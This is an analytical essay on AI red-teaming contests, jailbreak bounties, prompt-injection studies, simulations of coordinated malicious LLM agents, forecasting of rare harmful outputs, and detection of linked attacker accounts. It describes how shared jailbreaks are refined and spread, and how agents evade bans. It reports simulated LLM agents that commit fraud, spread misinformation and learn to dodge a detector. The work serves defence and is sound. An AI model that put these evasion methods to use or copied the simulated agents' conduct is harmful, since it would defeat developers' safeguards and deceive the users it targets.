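Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online arena where people compete for money by attacking AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The targets were AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a shopping site to carry out tasks. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and every model failed at least once in every setting. Participants averaged about 900 attempts each, while those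 at DEF CON averaged seven or eight conversations.

After the contest, the researchers pooled some of the successful attacks, which participants could not do. They selected 4,700 and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One try per setting broke each model in 20 to 60 percent of the settings, and ten tries broke most models in nearly all of them. Attacks that had worked on a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones too. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou said 15 to 50 percent of attacks carried over to other models. A group with a shared collection like this would have had working attacks on models that none of its members had tried.

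Gray Swan has since held narrower contests on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week round in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced both models. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, averaging nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else.

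An open contest can attract a persistent core of participants, as a jailbreak forum does. But the core participants in Gray Swan's contest worked separately, and most of the reusable attacks stayed with the people who found them. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in several settings with only small changes in wording. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. Four of the five families each came from a single participant. On a forum, hundreds of people could have copied and adapted these attacks, and the contest did not test how far the attacks would then have got.

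One very capable member could also greatly help a group. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks selected for beating Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5.

Gray Swan's rules keep participants apart. In the 2025 contest, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, people could register only once, could not use automated tools and had to keep successful attacks private for 30 days after it ended. For a contest at DEF CON, Gray Swan threatened to disqualify anyone who used "sock-puppets," meaning extra accounts under false identities. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company already has a Discord community of about 15,000 people. But Gray Swan normally forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks until it has awarded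 all the prizes.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyze the later contest, is more enthusiastic about such events. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them as a better way to measure how defenses will hold up against real adversaries. That is fair for adversaries who adapt and keep trying, but less convincing for those who share what they find or run many accounts. Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to switch off any extra filters, so participants attacked the models without some of the safeguards that customers would encounter.

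Newer rounds are more realistic in other ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists contests in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes IPI Black, a three-week contest against agents in the software customers use, which opened in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents requires more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people can now do the work. If the number of qualified people keeps shrinking, organizers will struggle to fill several independent teams.

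Another contest might have produced evidence about teamwork. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes the logs of a ten-day capture-the-flag event that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges and 72 solved them all. Half of the 217 solved ten or more, but only 34 percent solved the last challenge, which required several steps.

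The logs identify both teams and individuals, so they might show whether teams did better than individuals on the last challenge. Bozdemir and colleagues don't make that comparison. They count 217 active players in some places and 217 active teams in others, so it is unclear how many teams had more than one member. They also write that the data show how quickly attack strategies spread, but the number of solutions would rise over time whether players learned from one another or worked alone.

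### Bounties and newcomers

Bounty testers tend to move on, though a bounty can run for years and could in principle attract testers as persistent as a forum's regulars. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounties for ordinary software on HackerOne. The number of bugs found in a bounty grew roughly as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

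Individual researchers soon had diminishing returns within a program. The chance of finding a kth bug in the same program fell roughly as k^−1.85, while a researcher's total rewards grew as k^1.40. The expected payoff, the product of the two, therefore fell as k^−0.45 and was about a third as large at the tenth bug as at the first. Across all programs together, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19, so researchers did better by switching to a new program than by continuing to search an old one. Discoveries in a typical program also slowed with its age t, as t^−0.4, a rate at which there would be a quarter as many in the 32nd week as in the first.

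Maillart and colleagues infer that each researcher has a particular combination of skills and soon finds the bugs those skills can uncover. They advise managers to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping people who have already done well. But the evidence for the value of a large crowd has a weakness, because the data consist of rewarded reports and probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone in the data found at least one bug, part of the link between the number of researchers and the number of bugs is automatic.

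The advice to keep recruiting new testers is only partly right for a developer worried about organized adversaries. Newcomers bring fresh ideas, and their attempts are less correlated with earlier ones than further attempts by the same testers would be. But a bounty that keeps replacing its testers won't have anyone like a forum's core members.

Developers have begun to reward returning testers. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a five-tier loyalty program that OpenAI added in November to its bounty for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI will also run short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features, much as Maillart and colleagues recommended. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty on an unreleased system that started with participants from an earlier bounty.

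Bounties for AI misuse are more restrictive. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public program that pays for ways to hijack an agent, provided they work at least half the time. It also pays for ways to evade account bans or controls on automation, which is relevant to groups that depend on a supply of accounts. The program excludes jailbreaks, but in July OpenAI (2026) announced a continuing private program for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. The private program offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and may pay less for partial success. Applicants have to give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

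### Why contestants keep finds to themselves

Even without a ban on sharing, most contestants would have good reason to keep their methods secret. Gray Swan's 2025 contest divided some of its prize money equally among all successful attacks. In the company's own example, a $15,000 pool and 3,000 successes make each success worth $5. If a contestant with 30 successes explained their method and others used it to add 600 more, each success would be worth $4.17, and that contestant's share would fall from $150 to $125. They might also slip down the leaderboards, which carried larger prizes, or lose a $300 bonus for being first. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews.

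Prizes for complete bypasses can also discourage contestants from sharing partial ideas. If three contestants each have one of the three ideas a bypass requires, the first to share helps the other two without being sure of getting anything in return. All three may stay silent, and the organizer may conclude that the system is safe. Members of a hobby forum have no prize to lose by sharing their ideas, and posting earns them attention.

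OpenAI has come close to paying testers for combining their jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers bounty had together obtained answers to all ten of their questions, with at least half the detail, so a team prize like this would have given them a reason to work together. OpenAI's terms for a later round, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), mention no team prize.

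Prize rules could also reward the partial finds that people share on a forum. An organizer could have testers enter these finds in a shared, timestamped record. If somebody later used an entry to build a working bypass, the tester who entered it would get a fixed share of the prize, so testers could share finds early without giving up their chance at the money. Most trivial ideas would never earn anything, so testers would have little reason to enter them. But judges would have to decide which entries had contributed, and testers would argue about those decisions.

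An organizer could also pay testers when others reuse their jailbreaks, perhaps $50 each time another tester makes one work on a new request. This would favor reliable, clearly explained jailbreaks, the kind that spread. Friends could easily pretend to reuse one another's jailbreaks, so the organizer would have to choose the new requests, check the results and cap the total payout.

Payment for improvement would go to whoever makes an existing jailbreak more reliable. It should depend on the size of the gain, not the number of submissions. At $100 per percentage point, a tester who raises a success rate from 20 to 50 percent earns $3,000 whether they do it in one step or ten. A tester who delays submitting an improvement risks losing the money to somebody who submits it first.

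The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after Fable 5's return might help set prices. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. Reviewers may also raise the grade if a jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others that the company hasn't fixed, so a partial find could earn more credit than it would alone. But paying strictly by the score would be a mistake, because testers could raise the value of their finds by leaking them. A jailbreak gets no marks for being easy to obtain while a trusted tester keeps it confidential, but gets full marks once it is public.

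### A comparison at equal hours

None of these contests compared people working alone with people working together. But the experiments on collective search varied how much people shared, and an evaluator could adapt the idea to test safeguards. The design below is an illustration with invented numbers.

The evaluator recruits 30 existing teams of ten people and randomly assigns ten teams to each of three conditions. Each person works 20 hours over two months, so each condition uses 2,000 person-hours.

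| Condition | What team members may do |
|---|---|
| Isolated testers | Work alone with one account each and see nobody else's finds |
| Shared notebook | Work alone with one account each, but read and add to the team's written record |
| Standing team | Talk freely, divide the work and use several accounts each |

The evaluator should recruit whole teams, then have the members of some teams work separately. If the evaluator instead compared established teams with strangers, the teams might do better simply because they were more skilled. Time spent reading the notebook or holding meetings counts toward the 20 hours, since real groups also spend time coordinating. Everyone should earn the same hourly rate.

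The developer should leave its usual monitoring and bans switched on and repair weaknesses as it finds them. Otherwise testers gain nothing from extra accounts and never have to recover from a repair. The standing teams have several advantages over the notebook teams, so if they do better, the evaluator will need another condition to find out whether the extra accounts made the difference. In that condition, testers would discuss freely but have only one account each.

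The evaluator should record at least three outcomes for each team:

- **Time to the first find.** This is the number of person-hours, and also of days, before any member has a working bypass.
- **Number able to repeat it.** At the end of each week, every member tries to answer a fresh set of blocked but harmless requests. An isolated finder counts as one person, while a team that shares may count as ten.
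- **Uses before a fix.** This is the number of times members use the bypass successfully before the developer closes it.

Sharing could help or hurt a group on the last measure. One person who uses a bypass ten times a day gets 70 uses if the developer closes it after a week. Ten people could get 700 in the same week, but the extra traffic might alert the developer after two days, which would limit them to 200. Members of the Discord servers who hid their jailbreaks from public sites seem to have understood this trade-off.

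The test would take 6,000 person-hours. Wages would total $90,000 to $114,000 at the rates Anthropic paid its crowdworkers in 2022, or $1.2 million at the $200 an hour that cybersecurity professionals earned in one exercise.

Even at that price, the result might be inconclusive. Suppose three of the ten isolated teams find a bypass and seven of the ten standing teams do. If working together made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 18 percent of the time. Larger teams would benefit more from pooling, but the same number of people would form fewer teams. In the earlier example of a bypass that needs three insights, ten people who pool their insights would succeed only 6.5 percent of the time. It would probably be cheaper to start with an older system that has several known weaknesses, so that some teams in every condition succeed.

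### Legal protection, leaks and hostile recruits

Testers who imitate criminals for a developer need a safe harbor, which is the developer's promise not to take legal action against them. Existing safe harbors may not clearly cover AI. HackerOne lists a disclosure program, which Anthropic (2026) has since merged into its main bounty, as protected by the "gold standard" safe harbor. The listing's field for an AI safe harbor is empty, so it is unclear whether testers were protected.

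A developer also can't give permission on behalf of others. Under OpenAI's public program, people who test agents' connections to outside services must obey those services' terms. Members of Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials. No company could authorize testers to do the same, but it could create its own accounts for them to treat as stolen.

Rules that help a company recognize honest testers can spoil this kind of test. Anthropic's HackerOne policy requires bounty participants to create accounts with a HackerOne email address so the company can investigate their reports. A detector could easily identify those accounts by their addresses. To test whether it can trace linked accounts, the company would have to let testers use ordinary addresses and have someone outside the detection team keep the list of their accounts.

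A leak becomes more likely as more people know about a find. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of passing it on, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent for a team of ten, 39 percent for 50 people and 87 percent for 200. Organizers can limit what they publish. Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and only the British and American government institutes received the full set. Organizers have less control over what participants share, and Gray Swan's 2025 rule required participants to stay silent for only 30 days.

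Group work may also make it harder to protect testers from distress like that in the Korean study of prejudiced chatbots. Colleagues can support one another, but if the prize goes to the whole team, anyone who wants to stop will feel that they are costing the others money. Paying by the hour would reduce that pressure but give testers less incentive to succeed.

Organizers can recruit skilled testers who aren't hostile. The best performer in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice. Organizers can also recruit some teams that already work together. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports on researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, who broke into OpenAI.

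Some members of jailbreak communities will also help openly. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, built a game with Pliny and the jailbreak community BASI. Thousands of players tried to make models say forbidden words, according to LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024). The organizers planned to publish the data after a short delay, which suits people who like to share. But the stakes were low, and the same people might not accept the secrecy that a test involving weapons would require.

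Testers with a hostile motive are much harder to recruit than testers with a particular skill. People who attack a company for fun may lose interest once the company asks them to do it, and a fraudster on an hourly wage no longer depends on the fraud for income. Active criminals hired as testers would also learn about weaknesses before the developer could fix them. Maillart and colleagues worried that even ordinary bounty hunters might sell bugs on the black market, and recommended making legitimate payment quick and easy.

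Testing programs cannot recruit some adversaries in any case. Gray Swan bars participants from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and one of the four alleged members of Storm-2139 whom Microsoft named was in Iran. A company could reasonably invite hobbyists with a record of breaking rules to attack an old model or attempt a harmless stand-in task, and let only vetted teams test unreleased systems. It would then have to judge how well the hobbyists' results apply to the newer system.

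## Simulating and forecasting organized adversaries

A developer that can't recruit a criminal ring can still simulate one or estimate what one might achieve. A simulation can cover months of activity and use any number of accounts without distressing testers. But someone has to choose the simulated group's goals and abilities, so the developer needs to check the results against real groups.

### Facebook's simulated scammers

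Facebook built WW, a simulated social network whose users are bots. According to *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020), the bots run on Facebook's real code, which has hundreds of millions of lines, but are kept apart from real users. The software that handles friend requests between people also handles them between bots.

To simulate a scam, WW needs at least two bots. The scammer bot learns by trial and error, earning a reward when it finds a suitable target. The target bots follow fixed rules that imitate the behavior of likely victims. A layer between the bots and the platform controls what each bot can see and do, so engineers can try out a new restriction without changing Facebook's code. WW then searches for restrictions that make the scammer fail more often and hardly inconvenience anyone else. One option is to hide likely victims from scammers, which might work even if Facebook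 can't tell who the scammers are.

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, which WW has because it uses the real code, from end-user realism, which requires bots to behave as people do. End-user realism is much harder, and they list it as an open problem. They withhold the details of how WW impedes scammers and report no comparison between the bots and real scammers. Meta AI's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020) described the project as still in a "research-only stage." A later paper on WW, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, calls the system deployed but still treats validating its results as a research challenge.

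WW's realistic platform is useful for finding faults that appear only when users interact. Ahlgren and colleagues put these at up to a quarter of Facebook's most damaging bugs, and isolated testers could easily miss them. But the scam example provides little evidence about groups. It needs few bots, and Facebook ran more mainly to repeat the trial and average the results. A thousand runs of one scammer bot resemble a thousand isolated testers with identical habits. Ahlgren and colleagues mention that bots could cooperate, but give no results for bots that did.

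### Groups of language-model agents

Language models have since made groups easier to simulate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 AI agents on a simulated social network for 50 rounds. Ten of the agents ran a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents opposed the campaign's views.

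The researchers varied what the campaign agents knew. In one version, the agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times.

| What campaign agents had | Share of their re-shares that went to teammates | Re-shares from ordinary agents per campaign post |
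|---|---|---|
| A common goal | 82% | 0.75 |
| A goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 1.02 |
| A goal, teammates and regular meetings | 94% | 1.19 |

Once the agents knew who their teammates were, holding meetings did not increase their support for one another's posts, although it may have helped the posts reach other users. Regulars on 4chan's /pol/ board likewise need only a link and a vague hint to start a raid. But even agents that knew only the goal gave most of their re-shares to teammates, compared with the 18 percent expected if they had picked other agents' posts at random and everyone had posted equally often. They may have recognized one another by the hashtag, which nobody else knew at the start. Ten agents with the same instructions may also agree more readily than ten people would.

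Orlando and colleagues conclude that the agents' strategies closely mirror those of real influence campaigns. They base this on the agents having proposed tactics that earlier studies had documented, such as boosting popular posts and keeping to one message. Their measurements compare the campaign agents with the simulated ordinary users, not with accounts from a real campaign.

A larger simulation comes closer to testing the value of pooling. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, mixed 100 malicious agents with 900 ordinary ones and had the malicious agents spread misinformation or commit fraud in an online shop. After acting, each malicious agent wrote notes on what had worked for the others to read. Without shared notes, the group did less harm and adapted less well. However, the notes were about persuading users, not about getting past an AI model's safeguards.

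With the malicious agents' total activity held constant, 100 agents that each did a little also spread more misinformation than one very active agent, though the gain from each additional agent shrank as the group grew. Groups without a leader did more harm than groups with one, because agents that took orders behaved more alike. This fits the experiments in which people who copied one another too closely stopped exploring. But in the trade in fake Amazon reviews, each team of agents has an administrator who deals with the sellers, so a real group may need a leader even if its posts would spread better without one.

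Ren, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their agents act rationally, while real people may be more emotional. They don't compare the simulated groups with real ones. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) report similar simulations of fraud. But all three projects draw on the same simulator, OASIS, so if OASIS misrepresents how posts spread, all three may be wrong in the same way.

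The Yelp experiment suggests a stricter check, which is to train a detector on simulated groups and test it on records of real ones. If accuracy fell as much as it did when a detector trained on commissioned reviews was tested on reviews Yelp had filtered, the simulated groups would be poor stand-ins. Researchers could also give a simulation the first half of a jailbreak forum's history and test how well it predicts the speed at which new prompts spread in the second half.

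### Forecasting the worst answer from a small test

Forecasting starts from measurements of the AI model, so it doesn't require inventing an attacker's personality. A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests, but the public will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate the worst result across far more requests than the developer can test.

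A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same request, so Jones and colleagues estimate the probability, p, that each request produces a harmful answer, even if the model has never given one. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest. They then fit a straight line to these, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that the highest scores should fall roughly on such a line.

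Solving the equation for p gives the forecast. The worst of n requests should have a probability of about exp(−C × n^(−k)), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest one has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 100, has a 0.01 percent chance. A line through those two points gives k ≈ 0.125 and C ≈ 16.4:

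| Number of requests | Probability of harm from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

If the developer had sent each of its 1,000 requests once, it would probably have seen no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, among 100,000 requests, one would succeed about once in 50 tries. A person who found that request and sent it 50 times would have a 65 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, and could then share the request with others.

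To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

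Even a margin of a factor of ten would put the 2.1 percent in the example anywhere from 0.2 to 21 percent. The average error was larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, where the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for key information, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

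Of the methods discussed here, this is the only one whose results researchers have compared with known outcomes. But those outcomes came from more requests by the same language model, not from the public.

### When attackers adapt

The forecast assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, meaning that the probability of each possible request stays the same. Under this assumption, more requests make an extreme result more likely, but don't change those probabilities. Jones and colleagues say they studied "non-adaptive adversaries," and that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model's answers.

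Members of a forum change how they write requests as they learn what works. Suppose they find the request with a 0.1 percent chance of success. They try 100 variations of it rather than writing unrelated requests, keep the best and start again from that one. If each round doubles the chance of success, they will reach 12.8 percent after seven rounds. By then they will have tried 1,700 requests, counting the original 1,000. The formula's forecast for the worst of 1,700 requests is 0.16 percent, one-eightieth of the chance they reached.

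The members would need a way to tell which variation was better. At such low rates, that could take thousands of tries, unless partly helpful answers showed them they were getting closer. Shen's study of jailbreak sharing suggests that forum members can do some of this work for each other, because they often commented on whether a prompt had worked for them.

Changes by the developer also affect how accurate a forecast is. OpenAI's November 2023 update made the popular jailbreaks much less effective, so an October forecast of their success would have been far too high. A forecast based on how the old prompts performed right after the update would not have accounted for how much of their effectiveness small changes could restore.

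Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep updating the forecast with requests from real use, which would make it less vulnerable to such changes. If the worst request each week still kept turning out much worse than predicted, the developer would have reason to suspect that people were improving on one another's attempts.

### From red-team hours to the risk of misuse

Even an accurate forecast of the worst answer doesn't show how much harm would follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects the two. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a beginner cause large-scale harm.

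The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has completed after each hour of work. Bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks, so the developer adds a time penalty for each ban a tester would have received instead of banning the account. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. The result is E(r), the total time a person needs to get around the safeguards for r requests.

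The next step is to estimate how this extra time affects people who want to do harm. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that someone succeeds after t days if the assistant has no safeguards, and let Q be the number of useful requests they make per day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With them, the same progress takes longer:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Some people will give up before then. If a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, the expected damage per year is

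R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The developer subtracts the damage it would expect if the assistant didn't exist. The remainder is the damage the assistant adds, and the developer releases the assistant only if that damage is below a limit set in advance.

As a simplified example, suppose a harmful project takes 30 days at two requests a day, and anyone who finishes has a 20 percent chance of success. Half of the people who try would keep going for 30 days, but only 5 percent would keep going for 120. Without safeguards, 100 attempts lead to ten successes. Safeguards that take another 90 days to get around reduce that to one.

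### Replacing one attacker's effort with a shared cost

In this model, the attacker is a beginner with less than $30,000, whom Clymer and colleagues also call a "lone wolf." E(r) is accordingly the time one person spends. To model a group, a developer would have to replace it with something like

S(r)/N + c(r)

where S(r) is the total time the group spends finding jailbreaks and keeping them working, N is the number of people who use them, and c(r) is the time each user needs to obtain and apply them.

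In the example, the lone attacker spends 90 eight-hour days, or 720 hours, getting around the safeguards. If 200 people share that work, each person spends 3.6 hours on it. If each also spends two days learning to use the jailbreak, the project takes about 32.5 days instead of 120. Most of the people who would have given up now carry on, and the number of successes rises back to almost ten. Making the jailbreak ten times harder to find would add only about four days per person, so stronger safeguards would help much less than against a lone attacker.

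Members of a group rarely share the work equally. On a hobby forum, enthusiasts may do all of it for fun, and a person who wants to cause harm spends only c(r). In a paid network such as Storm-2139, that person pays money, which the developer would have to convert into time or include as a separate cost. The developer would also have to change the time penalty for bans, because one skilled member can supply accounts for the whole group.

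Clymer and colleagues warn that people who mean no harm may publish jailbreaks that others misuse. Their red team therefore keeps working after release, when it searches social media and may buy jailbreaks on black markets. Once a jailbreak is easy to find, these testers can copy it, and the measured E(r) falls to roughly c(r). The estimate is most likely to be too high before release, when there is nothing to copy, and after release for any jailbreak that circulates only in private.

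Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because each harmful project takes a long time, so a developer that responds within a month would be fast enough. They say a month would be too slow for harms that take only days to carry out. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems doubtful if the jailbreak becomes well known.

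Attempts are also independent in the model, but people who use the same jailbreak will tend to succeed or fail together. This correlation wouldn't by itself change the average damage, but it would make a very bad year more likely. An expected one success a year could mean one in most years, or none for nine years and ten in the next, and the difference would matter to a government planning for emergencies.

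No record of real misuse supports the example's numbers. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and most of its inputs depend on expert judgment. Its main value may be that developers who use it have to state their assumptions, including the assumption that attackers work alone.

### Rating a jailbreak as it spreads

After release, a developer can study actual jailbreaks instead of imagined ones. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating their severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

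Reviewers add up a jailbreak's scores on four axes: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. They may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could do so would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

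A jailbreak's ease of weaponization and discoverability can both change as people share it. Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak that takes great skill to use and reports it privately. It scores low on both axes. If forum members learn of it and rewrite it so a beginner can use it, its weaponization score rises. When someone posts it on a public website, its discoverability score reaches the maximum. The jailbreak may unlock the same things as before, but attackers now need less skill and time to use it, much as they do when c(r) falls in the safety case.

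Neither axis counts how many people have the jailbreak. A jailbreak that 200 members of a private server use every day might still score low for discoverability because outsiders can't find it. The scale also rates jailbreaks mainly one at a time. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if a forum has fifty others that together cover most of what an attacker needs. Reviewers can raise the level when several jailbreaks work together, but only if they know about them.

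Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and illustrates it with historical and hypothetical cases. Developers could later check the scale by seeing whether jailbreaks with higher ratings led to more misuse.

### Finding and fixing shared jailbreaks

A shared jailbreak works until the developer learns of it and fixes the weakness, so how soon the developer learns of it matters as much as how quickly it makes the fix. The imaginary developer in the safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks found by its own classifiers, through its bounty and on the internet. Some jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to public websites. If a developer had learned of them only then and fixed the weakness a day later, those jailbreaks would have worked for 110 days. Fixing it in an hour instead would have shortened that period by less than 1 percent.

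Joining the private servers might have warned the developer earlier, but members who wanted secrecy could have moved elsewhere. The developer could also search its own traffic for jailbreaks, since anyone using a jailbreak has to send it to the model. But a classifier that reliably recognizes a jailbreak would normally block it, so searching traffic works best for attacks that get past one safeguard and trigger another.

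After the US government's order in June 2026, Anthropic took up to 18 days to train a classifier for Fable 5 against the technique in Amazon's report. Since the model was offline, the delay exposed nobody to misuse, but it was much longer than the 24 hours in the safety case. Part of the time went to reviewing the evidence with the government. Anthropic has since promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It is also setting up a 24-hour team to watch the main channels for submitting jailbreaks. That will speed up its response to reported jailbreaks, but members of a private forum don't report theirs to Anthropic.

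Before release, a developer can test whether its repairs will hold up when people share jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose that when one red teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer should create variations of it, give them to other red teamers, and observe how much each of them achieves before the next update. They suggest this because jailbreaks may be too rare for a reliable test of repairs, but the method also imitates a forum in which many people adapt one member's discovery. The test would be more realistic if the red teamers wrote the variations themselves and could share them again after the repair.

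### Detecting linked accounts

Members of a group can hide their conversations from a developer more easily than the similarity of their behavior. In the simulated influence campaign, Orlando and colleagues compared accounts by the posts they re-shared, giving more weight to posts that few others had shared. Pairs of campaign agents averaged between 0.28 and 0.35, and ordinary agents averaged 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical behavior. An AI developer could similarly compare accounts by the unusual prompts they send. As with Amazon's shared reviewers, the links between accounts might reveal a group whose members look harmless individually.

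As with suspected raids, similar behavior doesn't prove that people are working together, since thousands of strangers may try a jailbreak they read about in the news. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) considers it essential to separate intentional coordination from spontaneous group behavior, but describes detecting coordination as a significant methodological challenge. When Ren, Xie and colleagues grouped their 1,000 simulated users by behavior, one group consisted mainly of malicious agents, but another mixed malicious and ordinary ones. Banning the whole mixed group would have punished many innocent users.

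Attackers also respond to bans. In the same simulation, an AI detector checked the agents every ten steps, and the platform banned any that the detector flagged. The surviving malicious agents noticed the bans and began to imitate ordinary conversation, and the detector then caught a smaller share of them. Its accuracy fell from 94.7 percent at the second check to 91.3 percent at the tenth. Even a detector that flagged nobody would have been 90 percent accurate, because 90 percent of the agents were harmless at the start.

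Real groups probably make up a much smaller share of users than the 10 percent in that simulation. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If one account in ten is malicious, 64 percent of the flagged accounts are malicious, but if one in 1,000 is, only 1.6 percent are. A developer could still use such a detector to choose which accounts to investigate, but couldn't ban every flagged account.
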